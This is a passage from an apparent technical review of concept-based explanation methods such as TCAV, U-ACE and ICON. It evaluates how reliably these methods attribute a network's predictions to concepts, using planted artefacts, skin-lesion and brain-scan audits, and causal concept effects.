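where the method tunes β and λ on the data. This is ridge regression with a separate penalty for each concept. If the two concepts above had those errors in every image, the second would have a penalty 4.8 times as large as the first. The fit also gives each weight a variance, and U-ACE ranks concepts by the weight divided by its standard deviation.

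The search for a matching direction is the weak point because it measures only whether a concept can be read from the layer. Ink that appears alongside the veil can also be read from it, so the ink would get a small error and a light penalty. The derivation of the error range also assumes that the probe images vary without systematic bias, which is rarely true of a clinic's photographs.

Piratla and colleagues first tested U-ACE by pasting a letter U or Z into the corner of photographs of cars and planes and training three small networks on them. For the first network every car had a U and every plane a Z, for the second the letters were random, and for the third they were swapped. The concept list had seven parts of cars, three concepts for planes and the two letters. U-ACE's credit to the letter U for "car" fell from the first network to the third, as it should, but so did the credit from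 the methods it was compared with. The probe images had the same mix of letters as each network's training images, so an explainer that only picked up the correlation between letters and cars would have passed even if the network had ignored the letters.

The methods differed in the next test, where Piratla and colleagues kept the twelve concepts and added up to 50 animal names unrelated to cars or planes. As the list grew, two ordinary linear fits to CLIP-based scores ranked the original twelve lower and lower, while U-ACE kept them near the top. This supports the paper's proof about long lists, but the animals were easy to reject because they did not appear with either class. The test did not include the harder case of an irrelevant concept that appears alongside a relevant one.

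A similar contrast appeared when every concept on the list was useless. Piratla and colleagues trained a network to separate red and green images from blue and white ones, then explained it using concepts that each combined one colour from each group. One ordinary fit gave "red or blue" a weight of −75.4 and "blue or red" a weight of 21.9, although the two phrases mean the same thing. U-ACE gave them weights of 0.1 and 0.

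They also repeated the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal on a similar scene network, with 730 concepts and 50 scenes. They measured a concept's importance by its rank, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranks differed between the two datasets by an average of 0.19 for U-ACE, 0.32 and 0.33 for the ordinary fits, and 0.41 for TCAV. The average was also 0.41 for a lasso fitted to human concept labels, so accurate labels alone do not prevent these shifts.

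Piratla and colleagues used that same lasso as their standard of correctness, and U-ACE came closest to it, with average differences of 0.09 on ADE20k and 0.11 on Pascal. Closeness to a reference that shifts so much is weak evidence of faithfulness. One of the ordinary fits came nearly as close (0.12 and 0.11) once they strengthened its penalty, though its ranks then moved by 0.46 between collections. On bird photographs, an average of only 1.34 of U-ACE's ten most important concepts were also in the reference's top ten, compared with 1.68 for TCAV. U-ACE is a reasonable defence against long concept lists and rare concepts, but these results don't show that it can separate a concept the model uses from one that occurs alongside it.

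### When a concept direction is itself wrong

Even when the weights are right, an explanation can be wrong if a direction labelled "horse" partly detects pasture. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut et al., 2024) calls such a direction entangled. It found that entangled directions made TCAV's results impossible to interpret in a melanoma task. The choice of negative examples (images without the concept) also changed what a direction meant. The paper recommends comparing the directions for related concepts and checking that the similarities make sense.

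In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed that a direction's accuracy in classifying new images, the test auditors usually use, proves little about whether it represents the intended concept. They studied 148 kinds of object in a 50-layer image classifier. For each one, they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 further images that the probe wrongly classified as containing the object, such as pictures without horses that it labelled "horse". They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives, so the second "horse" probe was trained without any images of horses.

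On real images of the objects, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the second probes 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

The main result is that a probe trained without a single example of its concept can be nearly as accurate. The 0.62 is harder to interpret because the first probe selected the second probe's training images, which makes their directions somewhat alike whatever the images show. Some false positives may also share real features of the object, such as four legs, so background may not explain all of the overlap. But pictures of what the probes responded to support the diagnosis. The "car" probe responded to road and vegetation, and the "building" probe responded to the upper corners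 of images, possibly because sky appears there in outdoor scenes.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to use alongside accuracy. Hard accuracy is a probe's accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random ones that lack the concept. The segmentation score is the share of a probe's positive evidence that falls inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little a probe's reading changes, relative to the change in the layer as a whole, after flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or swapping the background.

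They compared ordinary probes with probes trained to match object outlines. They also built versions of both that give a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image:

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary, ignoring position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Outline-trained | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Outline-trained, ignoring position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

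Ignoring position improves five of the six figures and lowers the sixth only slightly, so it is a sensible default for objects in photographs. Training on outlines helps with new backgrounds but lowers ordinary accuracy considerably, and it can't be used for concepts without an outline, such as image brightness. Even the best probe is only about 11 percentage points better than guessing on random backgrounds. This may be partly due to the test images, because an object pasted onto an unrelated scene looks unnatural. The segmentation score depends on how large the objects are, so it is useful mainly for comparing probes. Augmentation robustness was above 0.9 for every method, but in a layer with thousands of activations even a random direction would score highly, because it would be nearly perpendicular to almost any change.

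### How much correlation the methods tolerate

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly two concepts can be correlated before a method confuses them. They generated 382,459 sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They could set the correlation between positive sentiment and science as high as they liked by repeating some sentences. They compared linear probes with several kinds of sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. They scored each method by the correlation between each concept's true labels and the feature or probe output that matched them best.

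Linear probes' scores were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell, though probes remained the best method up to 0.9. Scores for SpADE, a type of autoencoder, were also steady up to 0.5, while those for the SSAE, another type, stayed steady even at 1.0. The SSAE learns from differences between pairs of sentences in which concepts change, and these pairs contain information that single labelled sentences lack.

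This is more encouraging than the results for horses and pastures, but the test was easier because the sentences came from a fixed grammar, had exact labels and varied in only four concepts. Photographs have many background cues, and the image probes had 100 training examples each. A correlation of 0.5 is also not a safe threshold for an additive explainer. With that correlation and a noise variance of 0.25, the earlier formula still gives ink a weight of 0.25, although the correct weight is zero.

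Mueller and colleagues also strengthened the autoencoder feature that best matched each concept and measured the effect on all the others. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on the rest. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects usually added up to more than the intended effect. The pattern looked similar at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9. Removing a correlation from the data can therefore improve detection of a concept without making it possible to change that concept alone.

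### Matching the probe data or breaking its correlations

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training images, and the retraining test above can confirm that they do. But probe images that closely match the training data also contain its correlations, such as the one between ink and veil.

The alternative is to choose images in which the suspect concepts vary independently. Doing so removed ink's weight in the earlier calculation. A simple way is to take all the examples for a concept from a single class, as the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises for the direction of a confounding feature. For ink, that means comparing marked and unmarked benign moles. Some correlation may remain, because even among benign moles, surgeons probably mark the more worrying ones.

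Breaking correlations by balancing the data also means discarding images. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 photographs. Of the 200 moles with a veil, 180 have ink, and of the 800 without one, 80 have ink. Only 20 photographs show a veil without ink, so a set with equal numbers of all four combinations can have at most 80 images. Those 20 may also be unusual in other ways, for instance if they all came from one doctor or one camera.

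If there are enough images, the explainer is worth fitting on both the matched set and the balanced one. If ink's weight is 1.02 on the matched set and near zero on the balanced set, the 1.02 probably came from the correlation. If the weight is high on both, the network may respond to ink itself, and the auditor should test that by adding or removing ink.

Another option is to push the concept directions apart without changing the data. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* adds a penalty that grows as concept vectors get further from perpendicular. On celebrity faces and synthetic birds, it made the vectors almost perpendicular within 300 rounds of training, and they detected their concepts nearly as well as before. But perpendicular directions may still be wrong, and too strong a penalty is likely to produce random ones. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that a large layer has room for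 so many nearly perpendicular directions that the requirement does little to identify the right ones.

### Pruning the list

A shorter list of concepts is easier to read and contains fewer irrelevant ones, but it is more likely to omit one the model uses. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) warn in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that any fixed set of concepts may miss important parts of a network's computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that probes find only the concepts someone thought to look for.

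The safest concepts to remove are those that rarely occur in the probe dataset, because there are too few examples to test whether they matter. The auditor should list them as untested, since omitting them without comment would suggest that the network ignores them. Near-duplicates are better merged than deleted, because the fit can estimate their joint contribution quite well even when it can't determine each one's share. Removing concepts because their weights are small is the most dangerous method, since a noisy veil detector can give the veil a small weight even if the network relies on veils.

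Random concepts are a useful control. Kumar and Ahuja tested several measures of faithfulness by replacing an explanation's concepts and importances with random ones. One measure passed the concepts through a small neural network, whose top class matched the original network's 97.6% of the time with random concepts but only 9.0% of the time with an exact explanation. If an additive explainer fits nearly as well with random directions as with named ones, its fit is not evidence for the named concepts.

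### Reporting uncertainty

A contribution of +0.60 for ink looks more certain than it is, so an explanation should give a range. The usual method is to repeat the procedure on different samples and report how much the results vary, as *ConceptSMILE* (2026) proposes for concept importance. This catches explanations that depend on which samples were drawn, but it may not show which concepts are poorly measured. Piratla and colleagues compared three estimates of uncertainty with the actual error rates of detectors for 215 concepts. The estimate from repeated sampling had a cosine similarity of −0.13 with the error rates, and U-ACE's estimate had 0.36, which is better but still modest.

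*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives each concept a range of probabilities, such as 0.6 to 0.8, and separates uncertainty due to gaps in the model's training from uncertainty due to ambiguous inputs, such as blurred photographs. This distinction helps because more training examples may reduce the first kind of uncertainty but can't remove the ambiguity in an input.

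A concept's score can have a narrow uncertainty range and still be wrong. *BaTCAVe* (2024), a method for explaining robot behaviour, rates an explanation as highly trustworthy when its concept probe is accurate and its score has little uncertainty. A probe for "horse" that actually detects pasture could meet both conditions, and more data would narrow the range without correcting the error. An auditor can reveal some of this error by reporting the concept's contribution and its range separately for each probe dataset. If ink contributes 1.02 ± 0.05 when measured on one set of photographs and 0.00 ± 0.05 on another, the choice of photographs affects the result far more than the uncertainty within either set.

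## Testing attributions with planted artefacts

If an auditor finds that ink contributes 1.02 on one set of photographs and nothing on another, ordinary photographs can't settle which figure describes the network, because nobody knows how the network uses ink. Testers can know the right answer in advance by planting an artefact. They paste an object into some of the images, control which networks can learn from it, and compare the credit the explanation gives the object with the credit it should get.

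### The procedure

1. Choose an artefact that the images don't contain, or remove every image that shows it.
2. Train one network on images in which the artefact accompanies one class at a known rate, for example in 40% of the melanomas and nowhere else. Train a second network on the same images without the artefact.
3. Confirm, without using the explanation method, that the first network relies on the artefact and the second does not.
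4. Explain both networks on the same audit images, in which the artefact accompanies the class.
5. Count any credit for the artefact in the second network as error. Across networks trained at different rates, the credit should rise with their reliance on the artefact.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. If the artefact were equally common in every class, a method that only detects correlations would give it no credit and so pass the test. U-ACE's test with pasted letters had a related weakness, because its probe images changed along with the networks.

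For step 3, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) defined a spurious score in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Among images that lack the artefact and that the network does not assign to the artefact's class, the score is the share that the network assigns to that class once the artefact is added. They counted a network as relying on the artefact if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every artefact. Rane and colleagues measured reliance by how much accuracy falls when the artefact is missing from the test images. They took the clean network's reliance to be zero, because it had no chance to learn the artefact. This assumption is reasonable, but a large object pasted over a picture can also change a score by covering something else, so the spurious score is the safer check.

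Kim and colleagues used this idea before either study. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then replaced a set share of the captions with random words. They trained four networks, each with a different share, and used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how much it had relied on them.

A tester can also plant a correlation, rather than an object, in synthetic images. Nicolson and colleagues generated pictures of simple shapes and trained networks to recognise striped triangles. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" scored highly too. The second network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so it probably did not need red, although red could still have had a small effect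 on its output. *Best of both worlds* (2021) reports a false alarm even without a correlation. Its network perfectly distinguished horizontal from vertical bars in test images, and colour was independent of direction, yet TCAV rated colour significant in two of three layers. Goyal and colleagues had found that colour received no credit in a similar balanced test.

An auditor with someone else's finished network can't carry out step 2 but can still run half of the test. The auditor pastes an invented object into the audit images of one class and checks how much credit the method gives to something the network can't have learned. This measures only false alarms, because finding out how often the method misses a real shortcut requires training a network that has one.

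### What TCAV finds with and without a hint

Adebayo and colleagues planted three signals in hand x-rays, knee x-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The networks sorted the hands into five stages of bone development and the knees into five grades of arthritis. In the hand x-rays, the signal always appeared with the pre-puberty class. The team trained five networks for each condition.

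For the hand images, they gave TCAV six anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, each with 325 images labelled by a radiologist. When they added the planted signal as another concept, TCAV distinguished the planted networks from the normal ones for the tag and the stripes, but not for the blur. It also did not wrongly flag the tag in normal networks.

The team then left the signal off the list, as an auditor who had never thought of it would. They compared the anatomical concepts' scores in planted and normal networks, and a statistical test found no difference for any of the three signals. A network that relies on the hospital's tag can therefore get similar scores for wrists and finger joints to one that relies on bones.

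Failing to find a difference with so few concepts is weak evidence that none exists. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) ran a more thorough test in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. For each of three artefacts, on two collections of simple shapes, they trained 100 planted and 100 clean networks. They then trained a classifier to tell, from an explanation alone, whether the network behind it was planted or clean. With concept explanations from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 57% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did slightly better than guessing even on images without the artefact. Concept explanations did worse than heatmaps and influential training examples in five of six comparisons, and heatmaps reached 100% in one.

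So the explanations contain traces of an unlisted artefact, but an auditor can't easily use them. The classifier learned from 140 networks already labelled as planted or clean, whereas an auditor usually has a single unlabelled network.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some were warned about possible spurious signals. Among people who saw TCAV scores, the median rating of a planted network was 3 without the warning and 2 with it. Among people who saw only predictions, the median was 4 either way. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV, and only with a warning, led people to reject a faulty network. But the warning also lowered TCAV users' median rating of the normal network from 4 to 3, so the gap between the two networks was one point with or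 without it.

TCAV didn't wrongly credit the artefact in normal networks, but in the skin-cancer experiment by Rane and colleagues, CAV scores stayed high for a lens artefact the network hadn't learned. One difference is that Rane and colleagues varied how strongly the artefact correlated with the class in the audit images.

### How ICON divides a layer's variance

Rane and colleagues released ICON in August 2026. It divides the layer's variance among all the concepts at once, whereas a linear probe tests one concept at a time.

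ICON starts with two tables, each with one row per audit image. The first holds the activations of the layer's units. The second holds the concept labels and the outcome, which is the true class or value the network should predict. ICON rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then works in two stages.

The first stage is partial least squares, a method for relating two tables whose columns overlap heavily. It forms one weighted sum of the units, h, and one weighted sum of the concepts, c, choosing the weights so that h and c have the largest possible covariance. Each set of weights must have a length of 1, since otherwise scaling up the weights could increase the covariance without limit. The method then subtracts what h explains from the first table and what c explains from the second. It repeats the search on what is left and stops when a new pair would add less than 1%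 of the total squared covariance between the original tables.

The second stage splits each pair's credit among the concepts by sequential sums of squares. ICON ranks the concepts by the size of their weights in c. It fits h using the top concept alone, then adds the others in order. Each concept gets credit only for the variance it explains beyond the concepts already included. ICON converts these amounts into shares of the layer's total variance and adds them up over all pairs. It reports the remaining variance as an unexplained share.

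The list includes the outcome so that it competes with the concepts. If a lens merely co-occurs with melanoma, and the layer correlates more strongly with melanoma than with the lens, the melanoma label comes first and is credited with the variance they share.

The earlier example, in which a is the veil, b is the ink, and their correlation is 0.9, shows how this rule works. At the output score, the layer is a single number, so there is only one pair, and each concept's weight is proportional to its correlation with the score. The table leaves out the outcome and compares ICON with partial R², the drop in explained variance when one concept is removed from the list.

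| Network's score and veil detector | ICON: veil | ICON: ink | Partial R²: veil | Partial R²: ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a, exact detector | 100% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| 2a, noisy detector | 8% | 81% | 8% | 9% |
| 1.1a + 0.9b, exact detector | 96% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

With exact detectors, ICON correctly gives the ink no credit when the network ignores it. With the noisy veil detector, the ink's correlation with the score is slightly higher than the veil's, so the ink comes first and gets nearly all the credit. Least squares does better in this case, splitting the weights almost evenly between the two.

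The last row shows the opposite error. This network uses ink almost as much as it uses the veil, but ICON assigns ink only 4%. Partial R² also gives small numbers, because it doesn't credit the shared variance to either concept, but their ratio reflects how the network uses the two concepts. Rane and colleagues chose ICON's rule to reduce false alarms when screening a long list, and they acknowledge that the data can't determine which concept should get the shared variance. An auditor using ICON could therefore miss a real shortcut when a slightly stronger concept accompanies it.

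### ICON on simulated images

ToyBrains is a program that draws small images from 16 visual attributes. Rane and colleagues used it to generate images, a yes-or-no outcome for a network to predict, and a pool of 100 concepts. Fifteen of the concepts change the image, and two of those also influence the outcome, so a network can use them as shortcuts. The other 85 have no effect on the image, so their true importance is zero. Sixty of these are decoys that have a correlation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with a concept that does change the image.

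The team trained 90 networks, 15 in each of six scenarios that ranged from outcomes driven entirely by the two shortcuts to outcomes driven mainly by a genuine signal. They found the true importance of each remaining concept by calculating how much of a layer's variance comes from changing that concept's value. Each audit used 500 images and 30 of the 100 concepts.

Error here is the share of credit that would have to move to make an explanation correct. At the penultimate layer, ICON's error was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives, which included linear probes, two CAV methods, partial R² and Shapley sharing. At the output score, partial R² was slightly better than ICON. An additive explanation divides up the output score, so in this simulation partial R², the simpler statistic, is at least as good as ICON for producing one.

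ICON's error stayed at or below about 0.3 at all three layers as the list grew from 5 concepts to 100, while the error of every alternative rose. ICON also needed fewer labelled images. Its error levelled off at about 250 images, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it at the penultimate layer.

The comparison favours ICON in one respect, because the simulation defines true importance as a share of the layer's variance, which is what ICON estimates. Probe and CAV scores measure other things, and Rane and colleagues note that part of those scores' error reflects the difference in scale. The simulation also leaves out the cases that caused problems in the table above. Its concept labels are exact, the concepts that change the image are independent of each other, and no decoy has a correlation above 0.6.

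The true values also depend on the layer. Two layers before the output, concepts that were visible in the image but irrelevant to the outcome accounted for 72% to 84% of the importance. At the output, they accounted for 1% to 2%. An auditor who looked only at the earlier layer would mostly describe what the images contain.

### Lenses and timestamps on skin images

For the skin-cancer tests, Rane and colleagues took a public image collection and removed 795 images that showed a real microscope lens, leaving 24,536. They trained one network on these images and nine more on versions with a synthetic lens added to 10% to 90% of the melanoma images. Removing the lens from the test images lowered the balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of the networks trained with it by 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points. The concept list consisted of the lens, a synthetic timestamp and seven artefacts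 already present in the collection, such as rulers and plasters. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) supplied the labels for those seven in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*.

In the false-alarm test described earlier, ICON assigned less than 1% of the credit to the unlearned lens throughout, while the linear probe assigned it up to 12%.

A second false-alarm test used two artefacts, a lens and a timestamp. The network had seen the lens in 40% of its melanoma images and relied on it slightly, but it had never seen a timestamp. Rane and colleagues pasted timestamps into more and more of the audit images that had a lens, raising the correlation between the two from 0.32 to 0.95. ICON gave the timestamp almost no credit throughout, but the probe and both CAV methods credited it. The test resembles the case of ink that accompanies a veil, except that the labels for the lens were perfect.

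The remaining test measured sensitivity by using the same audit images for all ten networks. ICON gave the lens more credit the more often it had appeared in a network's training data. Before the scores were rescaled to a common total, the probe and one of the CAV methods also gave higher scores to the planted networks, but most of their increase was between the clean network and the one with a 10% rate.

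In those images the correlation between lens and melanoma was only 0.30. The correlation would be much higher at a hospital that marks nearly every melanoma, and the melanoma label could then be credited with most of the variance that a real shortcut produces, as the veil was in the last row of the table. The false-alarm test covered correlations up to 0.94, so at high correlations there is stronger evidence that ICON ignores unlearned artefacts than that it finds learned ones.

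### Two audits of brain scans

Tests with planted artefacts measure a method's errors, but auditors want to use the method on networks whose shortcuts nobody planted. Rane and colleagues tried ICON on two networks trained on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They used 30 concepts covering health, income, mental state and scanner settings.

The first network classified people as frequent binge drinkers or people who never binge, with 60.0% accuracy against 50% for guessing. Men and women were unevenly split between the two groups, with a correlation of 0.23 between sex and binge drinking. ICON attributed about 40% of the output's variance to sex, more than to any other concept, and almost none to binge drinking once it had accounted for sex. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it credited binge drinking, body mass index and past addiction too, so an auditor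 could not tell from the probe whether the network had learned anything about drinking.

To check, the team retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, and its accuracy fell to 53.3%. About two thirds of its advantage over guessing had therefore depended on that correlation. This is good evidence of a shortcut, but it doesn't show which feature of the brain the network used, since the scans aren't labelled with a person's sex and the network has to infer it from something like brain size.

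The second network estimated people's ages with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to the other concepts together, leaving about 22% unexplained. Because age comes first in the order, its share is the squared correlation between the network's estimates and people's true ages. The 77% therefore measures accuracy, and a network that estimated age entirely from some by-product of ageing could get the same figure. The small contribution of the other listed concepts beyond age is more informative.

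The probe produced a different ranking, with employment status highest after age, followed by sex, reaction time, household income and blood pressure. Rane and colleagues took the top five concepts from each method, eight distinct concepts in all, and ran two checks.

In the first check, they drew two groups of people with the same spread of ages. In one group the concept kept its usual correlation with age, and in the other the correlation was close to zero. If the network had used household income as a stand-in for age, for example, its error would have been larger in the second group. For the six concepts they could test this way, the average error changed by at most 0.069 years, and no change was statistically significant. Employment status, the concept the probe ranked highest, was one of the two they could not test, because the youngest age groups contained no retired people.

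The second check was a conditional independence test. One model predicts the network's output from age and the seven concepts not being tested, and another predicts the concept being tested from the same information. If the two models' errors are correlated, the output is related to that concept in a way the rest can't explain. The test found such a relation for the date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of drinking, the three concepts ICON ranked highest after age. It found none for employment status, sex or income, the three that only the probe had picked.

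The agreement with ICON is impressive but depends partly on the significance threshold. Blood pressure, with a P value of 0.0065, narrowly missed the threshold of about 0.0063. The relations were also tiny, since ICON's largest share for any of the eight was 0.4%. Both checks suggest that the probe's ranking was mostly false alarms, but neither changes a concept in a scan to see whether the estimated age changes.

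### Why variance is not effect

ICON measures how much a concept makes a layer vary, whereas an additive explanation is meant to measure how much the concept moves the output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which these two quantities differed. The network learned to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, and it reported both perfectly on new examples. In the layer just before the output, the easy property explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. An auditor who treated variance as importance would have rated the easy property about ten times as important as the hard one. Yet *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes the two as having the same computational role, meaning that they make the same contribution to the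 desired output once the network has computed them.

ICON also rescales every unit to the same variance, so a unit with no effect on the next layer counts as much as one with a large effect. Rane and colleagues advise auditors to follow each concept through several layers, which helps because variance that the network does not use should fade before the output.

Variance in the output score reflects a concept's effect more closely, but it still depends on how common the concept is in the audit images. Suppose ink adds 0.6 to the melanoma score of every marked mole and is unrelated to everything else. If half the moles have ink, it contributes 0.6² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09 to the variance of the score. If 1% have ink, it contributes 0.6² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0036. Ink raises a marked mole's score by the same amount in both cases, but ICON's credit differs by a factor of 25. A low share can therefore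 mean that an artefact is harmless or only that it is rare.

ICON also assumes that layers represent concepts linearly. If a layer represents a concept nonlinearly, part of that concept's credit ends up in the unexplained share, mixed with the effects of concepts missing from the list. In the skin-cancer networks, that share was about 80% or more at every hidden layer. At the output, it was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for the one trained with the lens in 40% of its melanoma images. The network with the shortcut had the smaller share, probably because the lens was on the list. A large unexplained share is therefore a sign that the list is inadequate or the relations are not linear, but not that the network uses a shortcut.

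### Artefacts nobody thought to plant

A planted test estimates how a method treats artefacts like the ones the tester chose. Testers usually choose objects that are easy to paste and see, such as a lens or a text tag, which look much the same in every image. Pahde and colleagues distinguish these objects from diffuse artefacts, such as the slight shift in colour or brightness between two scanners. Blur was the only diffuse signal in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, and TCAV missed it even when blur was on the list of concepts to test.

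Planted objects may also be unusually easy cases for a method like ICON. Lampinen and colleagues found that features that are simple, common or learned early take up more of the variance in a network's representations. A pasted lens is simple, and the tester decides how common it is. A shortcut that combines several faint cues could affect the score as much as the lens but take up much less variance.

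Scores for listed concepts don't directly reveal a concept missing from the list, but *Hide and Seek* (2026) looks for an indirect sign. It trained networks with a shortcut planted at four rates and measured the average credit for a fixed list of genuine concepts, 26 for celebrity faces and 103 for everyday scenes. As networks relied more on the shortcut, both their accuracy on clean images and the credit for genuine concepts fell, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82. The shortcut did not have to be on the list for this decline to appear. However, detecting the decline requires comparison with other networks trained for the same task, and an auditor with a single network doesn't know how much credit to expect.

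Another approach is to search for candidates automatically. Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Pahde and colleagues look for images or internal directions on which a network behaves unusually and show them to experts. Once an expert recognises an artefact in a few images, a CAV fitted to those images can rank the rest of the collection, and the expert corrects the labels and repeats the process. This greatly reduces labelling, but a person must still recognise that what the method has found is an artefact, which is much harder for a faint change in brightness than for a ruler.

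## Testing whether attributions predict the effect of changing a concept

A planted artefact can reveal that an explanation credits something the network never learned, but it cannot show whether a contribution of +0.60 for ink is the right size. To check the size, an auditor has to change the ink and measure how much the score changes.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, set two conditions for such a test. The first, agreement, requires that the change predicted by the attribution match the observed change within a chosen tolerance. The second, validity, requires that the network's training covered the kind of altered input or internal state the auditor uses.

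In the mole example, the explanation predicts that removing the ink will lower the melanoma score from 2.00 to 1.40. With a tolerance of 0.1, any new score from 1.30 to 1.50 counts as agreement. But if the auditor removes the ink by covering it with a black square, the score might fall to 1.40 because the network reacts oddly to black squares, and the match would not show how the ink affects the score. A second photograph of the same mole, taken before the surgeon marked it, avoids this problem if the training images included plenty of unmarked moles.

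The prediction has to come from the original image alone, because an explainer that computes new weights for every image could fit the altered image as closely as the original, whichever concepts it credited. The auditor should therefore write down the predicted drop of 0.60 before running the explainer on the altered image.

An auditor can also change a concept inside the network. Madsen and colleagues require such edits to use values within the range the network normally produces, but that may not be enough when concepts occur together. If a layer's veil and ink signals almost always rise together, a strong veil signal with no ink signal is an unusual state, even though each value is normal by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of internal edits push a network into states it does not normally reach.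 Whether this matters depends on how the later layers respond to those states.

Comparing attributions with the effects of editing concept scores inside a network also can't detect concept leakage, where a score carries information beyond its named concept. When a linear layer maps concept scores to the output, editing a score always changes the output as its weight predicts, even if the score has leakage. Changing the concept in the input is the better test because it also checks whether the score matches the concept it is named after.

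### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues defined the causal concept effect (CaCE) as the difference between two averages:

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the network's output for image I, and E is the average over images. The expression do(C = 1) means putting the concept into every image and leaving everything else unchanged. Without the "do", the formula would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't.

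Of the 1,000 moles photographed at the clinic, 200 have a veil, and 180 of those have ink. Of the 800 without a veil, 80 have ink. Suppose a network gives a score of 2 to every mole with a veil and 0 to the rest. The 260 inked moles average 1.38 and the other 740 average 0.05, so a plain comparison attributes 1.33 to ink. But the average score is 0.40 whether ink is drawn on all 1,000 moles or removed from all of them, so the CaCE of ink is zero.

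TCAV has the same weakness as the plain comparison, since a direction fitted to red bars can also pick up "horizontal" when most red bars are horizontal. Goyal and colleagues tested this on several networks by recolouring each test bar, which gives the true effect of colour. The table shows four networks that learned from different mixtures of colours:

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Plain comparison | TCAV |
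|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A TCAV score is a fraction of images, so the 0.76 difference in the first row doesn't mean that TCAV overestimated the effect by that amount. More seriously, TCAV gave a higher score (1.0) to the network described earlier, which ignored colour despite a 90% / 10% mixture, than to the network in the second row, which used colour.

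Recolouring meets the validity condition reasonably well because every combination of colour and direction occurred in training, although in the last row only one vertical bar in 100 was red. Real photographs are harder to alter. Goyal and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code plus a class label and a concept label. One of their methods draws a random code, generates one image from it with the concept and one without, and compares the classifier's outputs. The other encodes a real photograph and generates a version of it with the concept switched.

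For the bars, the random-code method came close to the true effects, with estimates of 0.02, 0.44, 0.49 and 0.59. The method that starts from real images gave 0.00, 0.04, 0.26 and 0.30, so it missed most or all of the effect in the second row. The random-code method was also closer when Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into pictures of bathrooms and showers. In the most biased version, where the true effect was 0.694, it gave 0.651, and the method that starts from real images gave 0.345.

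The result was different for hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where the true effect was unknown. In the most biased case, the method based on real photographs estimated an effect of 0.513, close to the 0.523 obtained with StarGAN, a separate image generator. The random-code method gave 0.585. The agreement with StarGAN is weaker evidence than the result for the bars, because two generators can share the same mistakes. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator trained on street scenes might add cars when generating bicycles, which would reintroduce the correlation between them.

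They therefore recommend two controls. The first is to switch the class label itself, which should have a large effect. On coloured digits, the average effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. The second is to switch a random label that corresponds to nothing in the images, which should have no effect, and the average effect was 0.003. A generator that fails either control is probably badly wrong, but one that passes both can still confuse two correlated concepts.

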